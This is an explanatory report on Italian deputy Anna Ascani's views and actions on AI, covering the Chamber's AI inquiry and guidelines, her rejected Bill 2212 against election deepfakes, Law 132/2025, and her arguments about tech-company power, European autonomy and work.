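# Anna Ascani on AI, democracy, disinformation and the role of parliaments

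## Who is Anna Ascani, and from what position does she speak about AI?

Anna Ascani (born 17 October 1987) is an Italian politician of the Democratic Party, the largest party of the Italian centre-left. She has been a member of the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of parliament, since 2013 and one of its vice presidents since October 2022. She also chairs the Chamber's Supervisory Committee on Documentation Activities (the Supervisory Committee), which sets policy for the offices that supply deputies and the public with research and information. Under her, the committee investigated artificial intelligence in 2023 and 2024 and adopted guidelines for deputies' use of AI in late 2026. Her party opposes Giorgia Meloni's government, so she has far more say over how the Chamber uses AI than over how Italy regulates it.

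### Career

Ascani comes from Città di Castello, a town in Umbria. She studied philosophy, specialising in ethics, politics and religion, according to *Anna Ascani*, a speaker's biography from the Council for the United States and Italy (Consiusa). In 2014 she published a book on accountability in democratic politics, and in 2024 she finished a doctorate in politics at Luiss, a university in Rome. She first stood for her town council at 18 and entered parliament at 25. Her early parliamentary work concerned schools and culture, according to *Anna Ascani*, a profile from Luiss' journalism school.

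She has held posts in two governments, and only the later post involved technology. In September 2019 she joined Giuseppe Conte's second government at the ministry of education, university and research, where she was responsible for school buildings. The Luiss profile gives her title as deputy minister, while Camera dei deputati's *II Governo Conte*, the Chamber's list of the government, gives it as undersecretary. Both are right, since Italian law lets a government give the title of deputy minister to an undersecretary with a broad brief.

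Ascani took on the digital brief in 2021, when the Democratic Party joined Mario Draghi's government of national unity and she became undersecretary at the ministry of economic development. A decree of 9 April 2021, published in the Gazzetta Ufficiale (2021), the state's official journal, assigned her ultra-fast broadband, telecommunications, digital policy and "emerging technologies", above all those used in communications. It also made her responsible for dealings with Infratel Italia, the state company that builds broadband networks, and the Ugo Bordoni Foundation, which does telecommunications research. The decree does not mention artificial intelligence. The minister, Giancarlo Giorgetti, kept control of legislation, priorities, money and appointments. Ascani therefore had experience of administering networks before she took up AI, but she had not made rules for AI.

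### What her offices allow her to do

The Chamber has four vice presidents. Each deputy may write no more than two names on the ballot to elect them, which lets the opposition win some of the posts. A vice president stands in for the president of the Chamber, currently Lorenzo Fontana of the League, one of the governing parties. She chairs sittings, gives speakers the floor and applies the rules of procedure. She also belongs to the Bureau, the board of deputies that runs the Chamber's budget and administration. The president and the leaders of the parliamentary groups draw up the agenda, and a vice president has no authority over ministers.

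Otherwise she has the same rights as any deputy and, like any opposition deputy, has difficulty getting a majority. On 23 January 2025 she and 24 colleagues presented Bill 2212, against deceptive AI content in election and referendum campaigns (Ascani, Braga and colleagues, 2025, *Modifica alla legge 4 aprile 1956, n. 212, e altre disposizioni*). A later print of the bill records that the Constitutional Affairs Committee voted on 18 February 2026 to report against it (Ascani, Braga and colleagues, 2026). She had also tried to amend the government's text. On 28 May 2025 she spoke in committee on a proposal to bring the definition of an AI system in the government's bill into line with EU law. Just before her, another speaker complained that neither the government nor the rapporteurs wanted to change anything (Camera dei deputati, 2025).

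The Supervisory Committee is where she has had results. It is a permanent body that acts for the Bureau, and Chamber of Deputies' *Using Artificial Intelligence to support parliamentary work* (2024), the report of its AI inquiry, sets out its four tasks:

- It draws up general guidelines for the documentation work of the Chamber's offices.
- It makes proposals and gives opinions on that work to the Chamber's other bodies.
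- It lays down the criteria by which outsiders get access to the material, including through the website.
- It approves the Chamber's publications plan.

These tasks are all internal to the Chamber. The committee invited Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic to its hearings, but it cannot regulate them, and it does not examine the government's AI policy. The government's AI bill went to two of the Chamber's standing committees, one for transport and telecommunications and one for industry and trade.

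The committee's role is mostly advisory, even towards deputies. Its members come from both the majority and the opposition. According to Il Sole 24 Ore, Italy's main business newspaper, they received the draft guidelines on AI on 30 July 2026, and L'Opinionista's *Camera* (2026) reported on 2 December that the committee had recently adopted them. Briotti (2026), in *IA alla Camera, cosa prevedono le linee guida all'utilizzo*, describes the text as a handbook that invites each deputy to write a policy for their own staff, so each policy depends on the deputy's goodwill.

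### The rules around her: AI Act, Law 132/2025 and AGCOM

The AI Act (EU Regulation 2024/1689) sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few uses, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour. High-risk systems, such as those used to select job applicants or influence how people vote, must be tested, documented and overseen by people. For other systems, the main duty is openness. Chatbot users must be able to know that they are dealing with a machine, and anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake (image, audio or video that falsely appears authentic) must disclose it, unless they are acting privately and not professionally. Because the Act is a regulation, it applies in Italy without an Italian law to put it into effect.

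Law 132/2025, of 23 September 2025, is Italy's national law on AI. It states principles for fields such as health, work, justice and public administration, names the national authorities that apply the AI Act, and lets the government set much of the detail by decree. It also makes it a crime, punishable by one to five years in prison, to cause a person unjust harm by spreading, without that person's consent, images, video or voices that have been falsified with AI and could pass for genuine. Prosecutors normally need a complaint from the victim. The law began as a government bill, Camera dei deputati's *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2025), which Meloni and her justice minister, Carlo Nordio, presented and the Senate first passed on 20 March 2025. The Chamber approved an amended version in June by 136 votes to 94, with 5 abstentions, and Ascani's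 party voted against it. Her parliamentary group objected in the title of a briefing, Deputati PD's *DDL sull'intelligenza artificiale* (2025), that the bill lacked money, protection for workers and security for sensitive data.

AGCOM, the Autorità per le garanzie nelle comunicazioni, is the independent regulator for telecommunications, broadcasting and the post. Parliament elects four of its five members. AGCOM already plays a part in elections by enforcing the rules that give competing parties fair access to radio and television. It also coordinates Italy's enforcement of the Digital Services Act, the EU law on online platforms. Bill 2212 would widen its role. According to the journalist Mariolina Sesto, AGCOM would receive reports of fake or altered campaign content, order the immediate removal of that content and impose fines.

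### Her general position

Ascani's most considered statement on AI in general is the two-page introduction she signed to the inquiry report of February 2024. She writes that AI could improve people's lives, raise productivity at work and make democratic institutions considerably more efficient. She also writes that its risks "cannot and must not be underestimated", but does not name them. The report's summary, which comes from the whole committee, lists breaches of personal data and copyright, manipulation, and hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements by an AI system. Ascani gives a more distinctive reason why parliaments in particular must deal with AI, which is that the issues it raises "call into question the mechanisms of democratic representation". She does not explain how, but the committee gives part of an explanation in its foreword, where it writes that generative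 AI, which produces text, images, audio or video on request, will change how parliament makes and uses information and how representatives and the public deal with each other.

When Ascani presented the report on 14 February 2024, she described the committee's position as balanced, "né apocalittici né integrati" ("neither apocalyptic nor integrated") (Espansione TV, 2024). The phrase plays on the title of a 1964 book by Umberto Eco, which contrasted critics who saw mass culture as ruinous with those who embraced it. It commits her to little on AI, since few legislators would take either extreme position.

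Ascani's recurring principle is that "at the centre there is, and must always be, the person", as she put it at a 2024 ceremony for the winners of the Chamber's AI competition. In that speech, reported in Il Sole 24 Ore's *Chamber, from the platform for legislative texts to the chatbox*, she described the capacity to decide as what is specific to humans. By July 2026 she had turned the principle into a rule about responsibility. She said in an interview, Il Sole 24 Ore's *Ascani*, that AI should be "augmented intelligence", meaning a support for people's work, and that the final responsibility lies with whoever uses it. In a press statement that appears in Radiocor's *AI*, a news agency note of 2 August 2026, she added that AI must never replace the user's judgement. In a speech in Brussels that November, she gave a test that can be applied to particular cases. Radiocor quoted her as saying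 that a person must make the decision wherever rights are at stake.

Hardly anyone in Italian politics disputes the general principle. Fontana, from the other side of the Chamber, spoke of the centrality of the human being at the same ceremony in 2024, and the first article of the government's own AI law provides for an "anthropocentric" use of the technology. Ascani differs in the claims she attaches to it. She told the same audience that no innovation is neutral, and that without responsible leadership and structured regulation people risk subservience to "oligarchies interested only in profit and power". In July 2025 she applied the argument to states, saying, according to Adnkronos, that the European Union must aim for autonomy in AI or become a colony of the United States or China.

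Human control here means a user's control over a tool and a democracy's control over companies and foreign powers. None of Ascani's statements found in these sources is about advanced AI escaping human control or about catastrophic risk.

### Timeline, 2023–2026

| Date | Statement or act | Source |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | The Supervisory Committee, with Ascani in the chair, begins its AI inquiry | Chamber of Deputies |
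| 22–26 October 2023 | A committee delegation meets AI companies and Stanford researchers in the United States | Chamber of Deputies |
| 14 February 2024 | Ascani presents the inquiry report | Espansione TV |
| 2024, before September | She warns of "oligarchies" at the prize-giving for three AI projects | Il Sole 24 Ore |
| 23 January 2025 | She presents Bill 2212 on AI in election campaigns | Ascani and colleagues |
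| 28 May 2025 | She speaks in committee on the government's AI bill | Camera dei deputati |
| June 2025 | Her party votes against that bill in the Chamber | Deputati PD |
| 30 July 2025 | She says the EU must choose between autonomy and becoming a colony | Adnkronos |
| 18 February 2026 | The Constitutional Affairs Committee votes to report against Bill 2212 | Ascani and colleagues |
| 30 July 2026 | The Supervisory Committee receives the draft AI guidelines | Il Sole 24 Ore |
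| November 2026 | She speaks at the World e-Parliament Conference in Brussels | Radiocor |
| By 2 December 2026 | The committee adopts the guidelines | L'Opinionista |

### How much weight the sources bear

The best evidence of Ascani's views is her signed 2024 introduction to the inquiry report and the text of Bill 2212, of which she is the first of 25 signatories. A committee of several parties approved the rest of the report and the guidelines, so they show what she could get agreement on, which may be less than she wants. Committee minutes are official but summarise speeches in the third person, so they do not preserve her exact words.

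Most of her other statements survive in press notes and short interviews. Coverage of the Brussels speech is typical. Radiocor published two notes of a few sentences each, drawn from a press release, which give the lines chosen for release but little of the argument between them. The date of the speech is also uncertain, because Radiocor's notes are dated 22 November but L'Opinionista's *Intelligenza artificiale, Ascani a Bruxelles* (2026) had quoted it by the 19th. Texts like these are good evidence of what she favours but poor evidence of how she would answer an objection, because nobody in them puts one to her at any length.

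Translation is another difficulty. The English pages of Il Sole 24 Ore, the most accessible source for a foreign reader, are machine-translated. One of them places the Chamber's guidelines "In the House of Commons", which is a harmless error, but other errors affect Ascani's meaning. In the English version of her 2024 speech, she hopes that easy access to knowledge through AI will not prove "a blunder, a democratic hallucination". The Italian word translated as "blunder" was probably *abbaglio*, which can mean either a blunder or a dazzling illusion, and the second sense fits the sentence better.

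## How would she keep deepfakes and foreign interference out of elections?

Ascani proposed banning deceptive AI content during election campaigns and letting AGCOM block it quickly, without waiting for a court. The Chamber rejected her bill, Bill 2212, on 11 March 2026. She was right that Italian law had no fast procedure designed for such fakes, and most of the majority's objections did not answer that point. But the bill's procedure could have lasted past polling day, and it offered little against the foreign interference that worries her most.

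### Her argument

In the January 2025 explanatory report to the bill, Ascani and colleagues argue that deceptive content can undermine the vote itself, because people who cannot tell that a recording is false cannot form a free opinion from it. They cite a video that Elon Musk, the owner of the social network X, posted in the summer of 2024. It used a fake voice of Kamala Harris, then running for US president, to make her seem to call herself "the ultimate diversity hire". They also cite three laws that California's governor signed before the US election to curb such content, and the Romanian presidential election of 2024, whose first round the country's Constitutional Court annulled.

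The explanatory report does not mention slow trials or foreign states. Ascani made those arguments a year later in an interview with Sesto, *Ascani (Pd): 'Vote 2027, sanctions are needed to prevent Ia'* ("Ia" is the Italian abbreviation for AI). The interview is undated, but Ascani mentions an ongoing referendum campaign and treats her bill as still pending. The referendum took place on 22 and 23 March 2026, according to Camera dei deputati's *Resoconto stenografico dell'Assemblea* (2026), the record of an April sitting. She must therefore have given the interview before the Chamber's vote of 11 March, most likely in the first weeks of the year.

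Ascani said in the interview that Italy has "only the crime of deepfake", which is in Law 132/2025, in force since 10 October 2025. She argued that a criminal case takes far longer than a campaign, so the trial may start after the vote. A fake does its damage in the days before people vote, so she sees removing it in those days as the only useful remedy. She added that she worries less about individuals than about foreign powers that could distort the 2027 general election campaign.

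She is right about convictions, but she leaves out the urgent orders that a civil court can issue before any trial. She and her colleagues acknowledge these orders in a later bill, where they reply that existing remedies are slow compared with how fast content spreads. They give no figures for how long a court takes. Their reply is most convincing when whoever made the fake is anonymous or abroad, because the victim may then have nobody to sue.

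### What the bill would have done

The ban would have begun on the day the authorities called an election or referendum at any level of government, from town councils to the European Parliament. It would have barred anyone from creating or spreading deceptive or manipulated AI content about elected officials, candidates, parties or movements. It would also have covered AI content that could distort a campaign or its result through false representations, presumably including a fake picture of a closed polling station.

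An image, recording or video counted as deceptive if it falsely attributed something to a politician or party and people could reasonably take it for authentic. This depended on whether the alteration was easy to notice or, for material generated entirely by AI, whether its quality or the channel that carried it made clear that it was not authentic. Considering the channel helps satirists, since a clip on a well-known comedy account is less likely to fool anyone. The definition leaves out text, although the bill elsewhere counts text as AI content, so it is unclear whether the ban would have covered a false party statement written by a chatbot. It would not have covered a fake made with ordinary editing software.

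AI content also had to carry an electronic watermark and a visible notice at its beginning and end. As worded, this requirement applied to the same content that the ban already prohibited. The signatories probably meant that labelled AI content would be lawful because it no longer deceives, and Ascani describes the rule roughly that way in the interview, but no clause in the bill provides for this.

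AGCOM would have supervised all this. It could fine offenders between €10,329 and €258,228, according to the written report of the bill's rapporteur, Paolo Emilio Russo, in Camera dei deputati's *Resoconto stenografico* (2026). These amounts come from a 1997 law and are small for a large platform. In serious cases AGCOM could order internet providers to block a site's domain name and to stop sending traffic to IP addresses used only for illegal activity. The order would extend to any future address with the same content. AGCOM would also order a public notice that the content was false.

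The exemptions let broadcasters and streaming services show deceptive AI material for teaching, news or political satire, and let newspapers and periodicals publish it, provided they made clear throughout that it might not be authentic. An ordinary person who posted a labelled parody on social media had no exemption and would have had to argue that the label made it harmless.

Finally, anyone who spread deceptive AI content with the intention of disrupting a campaign or manipulating its result faced one to four years in prison. Unlike the existing crime, this one did not require harm to a person, so it could also have applied to a fake that harmed nobody in particular.

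### A fake posted on the Friday before the vote

To start the bill's fast procedure, the victim had to send a complaint to the platform and to AGCOM at the same time. The times below are for an invented case in which AGCOM takes five hours to decide.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Friday, 18:00 | An anonymous account posts a fake recording of a candidate |
| Friday, 20:00 | The candidate complains to the platform and to AGCOM |
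| Saturday, 20:00 | The platform's 24 hours run out and the recording is still online, so AGCOM can step in |
| Sunday, 01:00 | AGCOM issues an order without hearing the other side |
| Sunday, 01:30 | The 30 minutes for obeying the order run out |
| Sunday, 07:00 | The polls open |

The recording stays online for up to 31.5 hours, and the procedure ends in time only because AGCOM works through the night. The bill set no deadline for AGCOM's decision. It required AGCOM to write detailed rules within 60 days of the law's entry into force, ensuring the "necessary timeliness". Even if AGCOM decided instantly, a platform that used all the time it was allowed could leave any fake reported after 06:30 on Saturday online until the polls had opened. Candidates are also least able to reply during those hours, because Italian law bans rallies and new election posters from the day before the vote.

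In the interview, Ascani makes the procedure sound quicker than it is in the bill. She told Sesto that when a political entity reports false content, AGCOM "can request its removal within 24 hours". The bill gives those 24 hours to the platform, and AGCOM can use the fast procedure only after they have passed. The machine translation may have blurred her wording, but the difference matters because speed was the bill's selling point. Italy already has a stricter rule for intimate images. When someone reports that such images of them are circulating or may soon circulate, the data protection authority must itself act within 48 hours.

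The 30-minute rule also had a gap. Ascani and colleagues imposed it on those who had received the victim's complaint, meaning the platform or website. But AGCOM would also address its blocking orders to internet access providers, who would have received no complaint, and the text does not clearly bind them to the half hour.

### Foreign states and the Romanian precedent

Fines and prison sentences will hardly deter a foreign intelligence service. Removal is the only part of the bill that could work against one, because it does not depend on catching the author. The bill expressly allowed the fast procedure when nobody could identify who ran the site. It contained no provision specifically about foreign actors.

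Bill 2212 fits the Romanian case less well than its signatories suggest. On 6 December 2024 the Constitutional Court annulled the first round, which Călin Georgescu, a far-right outsider, had won after a surge on TikTok. The bill's explanatory report quotes the court as saying that the use of digital technology and AI in campaigns "must be transparent", and it describes a European Commission order for TikTok to preserve its records on how it recommends videos and handles coordinated fake accounts. All of this concerns how material reached voters. The court objected largely that Georgescu's videos had been massively promoted without the markings that Romanian law requires of election material, while he had declared no campaign spending. A genuine video of a candidate is not deceptive content under Bill 2212, even if somebody secretly pays accounts to push it to millions of people.

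Article 3 of the bill, which drew far less attention, was more relevant to the Romanian problem. It would have made AGCOM responsible for enforcing most of a 2024 EU regulation on political advertising, which requires advertisements to show who paid for them. The data protection authority would have enforced the regulation's limits on targeting voters. The regulation's Article 5 also bars most sponsors from outside the EU from buying political advertising in the three months before a vote, but the bill assigned AGCOM only Articles 7 to 17 and 21.

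### Do deepfakes change votes?

Neither Ascani nor her party offered evidence that deepfakes sway voters. In the Chamber's debate on 20 February 2026, her party colleague Andrea Casu said that 44 million Italians use social media and that, according to AGCOM, one in two gets news mainly from the internet. These figures show how many people a fake could reach, but not how many would believe it or vote differently because of it.

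In a study of 5,750 Americans published in the *Journal of Politics* in 2025, Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger showed some participants a deepfake video of a politician in an invented scandal. Others got the same story as an audio recording or a written headline. Up to half of the participants found the video credible, but no more so than the audio or text. The researchers made their clips around 2020, long before today's video generators, so the result may understate how convincing current deepfakes are.

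If the finding still holds, it weakens the case for a law that singles out AI, since a well-timed false headline could do as much harm. But the experiment did not test Ascani's concern about fakes that appear too late for anyone to correct them. Participants answered questions straight after seeing the material, and the experiment measured what they believed, not how they voted.

### The majority's objections

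The Chamber's transport and communications committee gave the fullest case against the bill. It shared the aim but objected that the text overlapped with European and Italian law:

- The AI Act already has rules for high-risk systems that influence voters and for disclosing deepfakes.
- The bill's definitions differed from the Act's definition of a deepfake, and some were stricter.
- The labels had to follow "internationally recognised" standards that the bill did not name, and it ignored the European bodies that write standards under the Act.
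- AGCOM's powers could clash with those of the Agency for Digital Italy and the National Cybersecurity Agency, which Law 132/2025 made the national authorities for AI.
- Besides its deepfake crime, Law 132/2025 had empowered the government to write further rules, including penalties and powers to stop the spread of illegal AI content.

The complaints about definitions and labels were fair, since a broadcaster should not have to work out which of two definitions applies to the same clip. But the majority could have fixed these drafting faults by amending the text, and the faults have no bearing on speed. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has required anyone who makes or publishes a deepfake to disclose it. Someone who wants to deceive voters will ignore that duty, and it does not oblige platforms to take anything down. The Act's high-risk rules concern how companies build and use AI systems.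 Giovanni Maiorano of Brothers of Italy, Meloni's party, assured the Chamber that the Act would be fully in operation by August 2026, in time for the next elections. But three months before he spoke, the European Commission had proposed postponing the high-risk rules, in this case until as late as December 2027.

Only the point about the government's powers could have answered Ascani, because rules to stop the spread of illegal content might include a fast procedure. But in February 2026 the government still only had permission to make such rules, so a candidate could not have used them. Maiorano argued that the law "already" had the right means to deal with the problem, but the two he named that were in force, the new crime and the AI Act, set no time limit for removal.

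The Digital Services Act requires platforms to act on reports of illegal content without undue delay but sets no fixed deadline, which Ascani treats as a gap for Italy to fill. The Act is also meant to give platforms the same duties across the EU, which leaves individual countries little room to add their own. A platform could well have challenged a national 24-hour limit in court on that basis.

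### Free speech and blunt blocking

The signatories acknowledged in the explanatory report that the subject was delicate and that they had to protect freedom of information, parody and satire. The fast procedure made this hardest, because AGCOM would have decided without hearing the person who posted the content, who could only complain afterwards. Suppose a genuine recording embarrasses a candidate on the Friday before the vote, and the candidate reports it as a fake. The platform would risk a fine for leaving the recording up, but the bill set no penalty for removing lawful material or making a false complaint. Many platforms would take the recording down, and restoring it on Monday would be too late to inform voters.

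California's experience shows how hard it is to separate dangerous deepfakes from satire. The man who made the fake Harris video, the bill's leading example of a dangerous deepfake, had presented it as parody, and he sued over one of the laws that Ascani and her colleagues cite. In October 2024, three months before they presented their bill, a federal judge blocked most of that law as a likely breach of free speech. American courts protect political speech more strongly than European ones, so an Italian court might have judged differently.

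Blocking was also the wrong tool for the most likely case, a single video on a platform such as TikTok or X. AGCOM can block a small website that exists to spread fakes and little else is lost, but blocking a platform's domain would cut off the whole platform, and its IP addresses are also used for legal activity. Yet the fast procedure provided only for blocking orders. Italy already blocks pirated sports broadcasts in a similar way, also with a 30-minute limit, and in October 2024 that system cut off part of Google Drive for several hours.

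### Rejection, and a second attempt

The constitutional affairs committee took up the bill in June 2025. It approved none of the 11 amendments and, on 18 February 2026, recommended rejecting the bill. Two days later, Casu conceded in the debate that the bill was "dated, in part superseded", and offered to work with the majority to update it. Russo submitted his report in writing, and the government's representative chose not to speak.

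By then Ascani had complained to Sesto that the majority shared her concern but had produced only amendments to delete the text, "the classic means of blocking opposition bills without debate". The votes on 11 March support her complaint. According to Camera dei deputati's *Allegato A* (2026), the annex to that day's record, the Chamber approved one amendment that deleted Article 1 and another that deleted Article 2 and the two closing articles. It then voted against keeping Article 3, which left no text, so the bill counted as rejected. Ascani's amendment to add references to the AI Act, the Digital Services Act and Law 132/2025 lapsed when Article 1 was deleted. It would have answered the charge that the bill ignored these laws, but it would not have corrected the definitions.

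The bill might have lost its main purpose even if it had passed. The budget committee made its approval conditional on removing AGCOM's fines, the blocking powers and the 24-hour procedure, because the constitution requires new spending to be funded. That would have left the ban, the labels and the prison sentence, and the law would have depended on the criminal courts, which Ascani considers too slow.

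Two months later she tried again with a broader bill, Bill 2927 of 11 May 2026, which her party's leader, Elly Schlein, also signed. It covers harmful deepfakes of any kind and at any time, whereas her first bill on the subject, from October 2023, dealt only with transparency about AI-generated content (Ascani, Casu and colleagues (2023), in *Disposizioni per assicurare la trasparenza nella pubblicazione e diffusione di contenuti*). In the new bill's explanatory report, Ascani, Schlein and colleagues (2026), in *Disposizioni per la tutela dell’identità personale contro la diffusione di immagini*, adopt the AI Act's definition of a deepfake, which meets one of the transport committee's objections. Platforms would have two hours to remove sexual deepfakes, whose victims are mostly women, and 24 hours to remove others. AGCOM could order removal of the item itself and would reserve domain and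 IP blocking for serious or repeated cases, which is a clear improvement on Bill 2212. The explanatory report still contains no deadline for AGCOM's decision, and platforms would still have 24 hours to remove a political deepfake.

So far the parties have agreed only on a promise for the 2027 campaign. Il Giornale's *Patto Schlein-Meloni contro l’Ai in campagna elettorale* (2026) reported that in July 2026 Schlein called on all parties not to use AI to attribute invented words or facts to opponents, and Meloni replied "I agree". A comment piece, Creatori di Futuro's *Deepfake al voto l’Italia ha un’opportunità di leadership europea*, compares a voluntary pledge without penalties to a handshake without a contract, and calls for AGCOM to be able to order removal within 24 hours. The pledge may restrain the parties' own campaign staff, but it does not bind anonymous accounts or the foreign powers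 that Ascani named as her chief concern.

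## What does she say about the power of technology companies and about work?

Ascani argues that too few companies control AI and that Europe depends too heavily on the United States and China. The available figures largely support her. But she tends to treat the two problems as one, and the remedy she promoted in 2025, AI systems owned by Europeans, would mainly reduce Europe's dependence. On work, she wants a person to be responsible for any decision that affects rights, and she wants training and social protection for people whose tasks disappear. She has not said what that protection would cost or who would receive it.

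### The Brussels speech

Ascani spoke at the World e-Parliament Conference, held in the European Parliament, on 18 November 2026. The date comes from L'Opinionista's *Intelligenza artificiale e Parlamenti, a Bruxelles Ascani ne parla con Benanti* (2026), since Radiocor's later notes do not establish it. The announcement listed her for 14:30 and also named as speakers Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan theologian who works on the ethics of AI, and Cecilia Strada, a member of the European Parliament.

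Ascani said that a few companies in a few countries hold most of the data, computing power and talent that determine how AI develops. She therefore called for strong universities and solid public research, "so that knowledge does not stay concentrated in private laboratories", according to Aise's *World e-Parliament Conference*.

Much of the rest followed the organisers' brief. The preliminary programme, the Inter-Parliamentary Union's *World e-Parliament Conference 2026* (2026), describes a session at that hour on spreading the benefits of AI while protecting children and workers and preserving human dignity. Ascani spoke about young people, work and dignity. The brief does not mention public research, so her remarks on it are better evidence of her own priorities.

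Public research could weaken the companies' control over knowledge, since universities publish their findings and train people who don't have to work for the companies. But researchers also need computing power, one of the resources she says the companies control. She did not say whether public laboratories should build large models, which would cost far more, or only study those that companies build. It is also unclear from the published extracts whether Italy or the EU would pay.

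### Private power and foreign dependence

Her fullest statement on the power of technology companies is her speech in the Chamber on 25 June 2025, before its final vote on the government's AI bill. She began by saying there was some truth in the familiar saying that the United States innovates, China copies and the EU regulates. Europe should keep regulating, she said, but it also needed ways to fight "the new oligarchies" of AI. According to the Camera dei deputati record, she called European proprietary systems "the only way" to do so. She wanted the 27 EU countries to pool their investment in a European cloud and European large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Otherwise, she warned, Europeans could only choose whose colony to be.

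A month later, on 30 July, she returned to the second half of this argument at a book launch. Adnkronos reported her as saying that the United States and China were the only two global actors, and that Europe needed a common strategy and "unprecedented investments" to avoid a future as a spectator.

Ascani links concerns about technology companies with concerns about Washington, and the two often involve the same firms because the most powerful AI companies are mostly American. In the June speech she asked whether the government was answering to citizens or to "some friend" outside Europe who tries to lay down the law in Italy through his social network. She did not name him, but the description fits Elon Musk.

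The problems still need different remedies. If Mistral, a French company that builds large language models, replaced an American supplier throughout Italy's public offices, Italy would be less exposed to a decision in Washington to cut off the service. But a private company outside democratic control would still decide how to train the model, what to charge and what to keep secret. European ownership would help a little with private power, because regulators can more easily enforce their rules against a company based in the EU and a new competitor gives customers more choice.

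Ascani probably used "proprietary" to mean systems that Europe owns, but in software the word usually means that the owner keeps the code closed. A closed European model would do little for the public knowledge she asked for in Brussels.

The table sets out how far each measure she has supported would help with each problem.

| Measure | Power of private companies | Dependence on the US and China |
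|---|---|---|
| A European commercial champion | Little effect, apart from more competition | Reduces it |
| Public research with its own computing power | Reduces it if results are open | Reduces it if Europe owns the computers |
| Disclosure of algorithms and training methods | Makes companies easier to check | Little effect |
| Preference for European suppliers | Little effect | Reduces it |
| An independent AI regulator | Reduces it if the regulator has strong powers | Little effect |

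The June speech attacks oligarchies but notably does not mention competition law, the usual public remedy for concentrated private power.

Her wish for European technology has wide support. On 12 November 2026, six days before she spoke in Brussels, the European Parliament voted 405 to 133, with 60 abstentions, for a resolution that favours European AI tools, particularly in EU institutions, and seeks "strategic autonomy" across the AI industry (The Brussels Times, *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance*, 2026). Concern about concentrated power is also common among parliamentarians. At an international parliamentary conference on AI in November 2025, more than 200 participants rejected such concentration in a declaration, according to the Inter-Parliamentary Union.

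### How concentrated is AI?

Ascani gave no figures for her claim in the published parts of the Brussels speech. The best test of the part about computing power is *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), for which Konstantin Pilz, James Sanders, Robi Rahman and colleagues compiled data on 500 AI supercomputers. The United States had about 75% of the computing performance in this dataset and China 15%, leaving about 10% for all other countries, including those in Europe. Companies' share rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, while the share held by governments and universities fell.

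These shares are estimates, because the data cover only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputing performance and owners do not always disclose what they have. The figures are also more than a year old. But the gaps between countries are so wide that moderate errors would not overturn the finding.

Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 40 notable AI models from American institutions in 2024, 15 from Chinese ones and three from Europe. Companies built nearly 90% of that year's notable models.

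So Ascani is right that AI development is concentrated in a few countries and mostly in private hands. Neither source shows how much the few largest companies together own, and neither has figures to test her claims about data and talent.

### Italy's AI law and the majority's reply

Ascani's main complaint about the bill that became Law 132/2025 was its lack of funding. The bill had 28 articles and a closing clause requiring that it add nothing to public spending, which she called "the elephant in the room". She asked how the government could find money for its migrant centres in Albania but not "a euro" for AI. At the book launch in July, she called the bill a huge missed opportunity.

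She was right that the bill brought no new public money, but it did allow the state to invest up to €1 billion from an existing venture capital fund in companies working on AI, cybersecurity, quantum computing and related fields. According to the news agency 9colonne, the bill also included tax incentives and funds for experimental projects. A billion euros is still small compared with what the leading American companies spend.

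Her party's comparison with France was weaker. The Deputati PD briefing contrasts Italy with a French commitment of €100 billion. President Emmanuel Macron did announce €109 billion of AI investment in February 2025, but most of it was private money, including €30–50 billion from the United Arab Emirates and €20 billion from Brookfield, a Canadian investor. Attracting foreign capital is not really the independence that Ascani has in mind.

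The majority defended the bill on different grounds. Riccardo Zucconi of Brothers of Italy said that a law of principles would stay useful longer than a detailed one because the field moves so fast. He also said the bill would protect Italians from the excessive power of "Big Tech", though he did not explain which provision would do so. His clearest example was simpler rules on using data for scientific research, which he said would give fair access to knowledge without favouring those who amass large amounts of data.

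Andrea Barabotti of the League blamed European regulation for holding back innovation. He compared it to making the inventors of the combustion engine invent speed cameras first. He put annual AI investment at more than 450 billion in the United States, more than $300 billion in China and less than 100 billion in Europe, without giving a source. Yet he ended close to Ascani's position, saying that Italy and Europe must build their own technology hub or become "a passive market" for technology and data controlled elsewhere. He also conceded much of her point about funding when he said that the legal framework was not enough and that budget choices would help decide the outcome.

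The two sides disagreed more sharply about who should supervise AI. The government appoints the heads of both national AI authorities, the Agency for Digital Italy and the National Cybersecurity Agency. Ascani called this "madness" and told the majority that it would see the danger once it was in opposition. Zucconi replied that the arrangement followed the AI Act. That addresses whether it was lawful, but not her objection that any government, including one led by her own party, could misuse its influence over the agencies.

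Some of her other criticisms went too far. She said the government had refused her party's attempt to write the principle of transparency into the bill, starting with the definitions. But Article 3 already listed transparency among the bill's general principles, along with the requirement that people be able to understand and explain AI systems. The bill did lack a specific duty on companies to disclose their algorithms and training methods. Her party also welcomed its own successful amendment against duties beyond those in EU law, which makes it harder to demand such a rule from Italy alone.

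She did win an amendment that she described as a rule to choose Italian and European technology wherever possible. The party briefing describes a narrower rule, under which the National Cybersecurity Agency is to give priority to Italian and European organisations when it develops AI.

### Who answers for a decision?

In Brussels, Ascani said that whenever rights are at stake, "responsibility for the decision must lie with a person", according to Radiocor. This could mean that a person must make the decision, or only that a person must answer for it afterwards.

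The difference would matter to a job applicant. Suppose a company receives 2,000 applications, software ranks them, and a manager interviews the top 20 and signs the rejection letters. The manager is responsible for all 2,000 outcomes but has not considered 1,980 of the applicants. If Ascani only wants somebody to be accountable, the company already meets her demand. If she wants human judgement in each case, the manager would have to read far more applications, and the software would save much less time.

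EU law already contains rules of this kind. The General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, to avoid fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. A stricter 2024 directive on platform work requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a courier's or driver's account. Ascani's principle would go further if it covered every right and every sector, but she has not said which rights count or how much a person must check.

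### Training, social protection and the jobs at risk

She also demanded investment in training and social protection so that people whose tasks disappear keep their dignity. In the June 2025 speech she had warned more specifically that AI could replace jobs, "in particular creative" ones, and linked this to the government's refusal to strengthen copyright. She also said AI could help prevent deaths at work, but found "no trace" of this in the bill.

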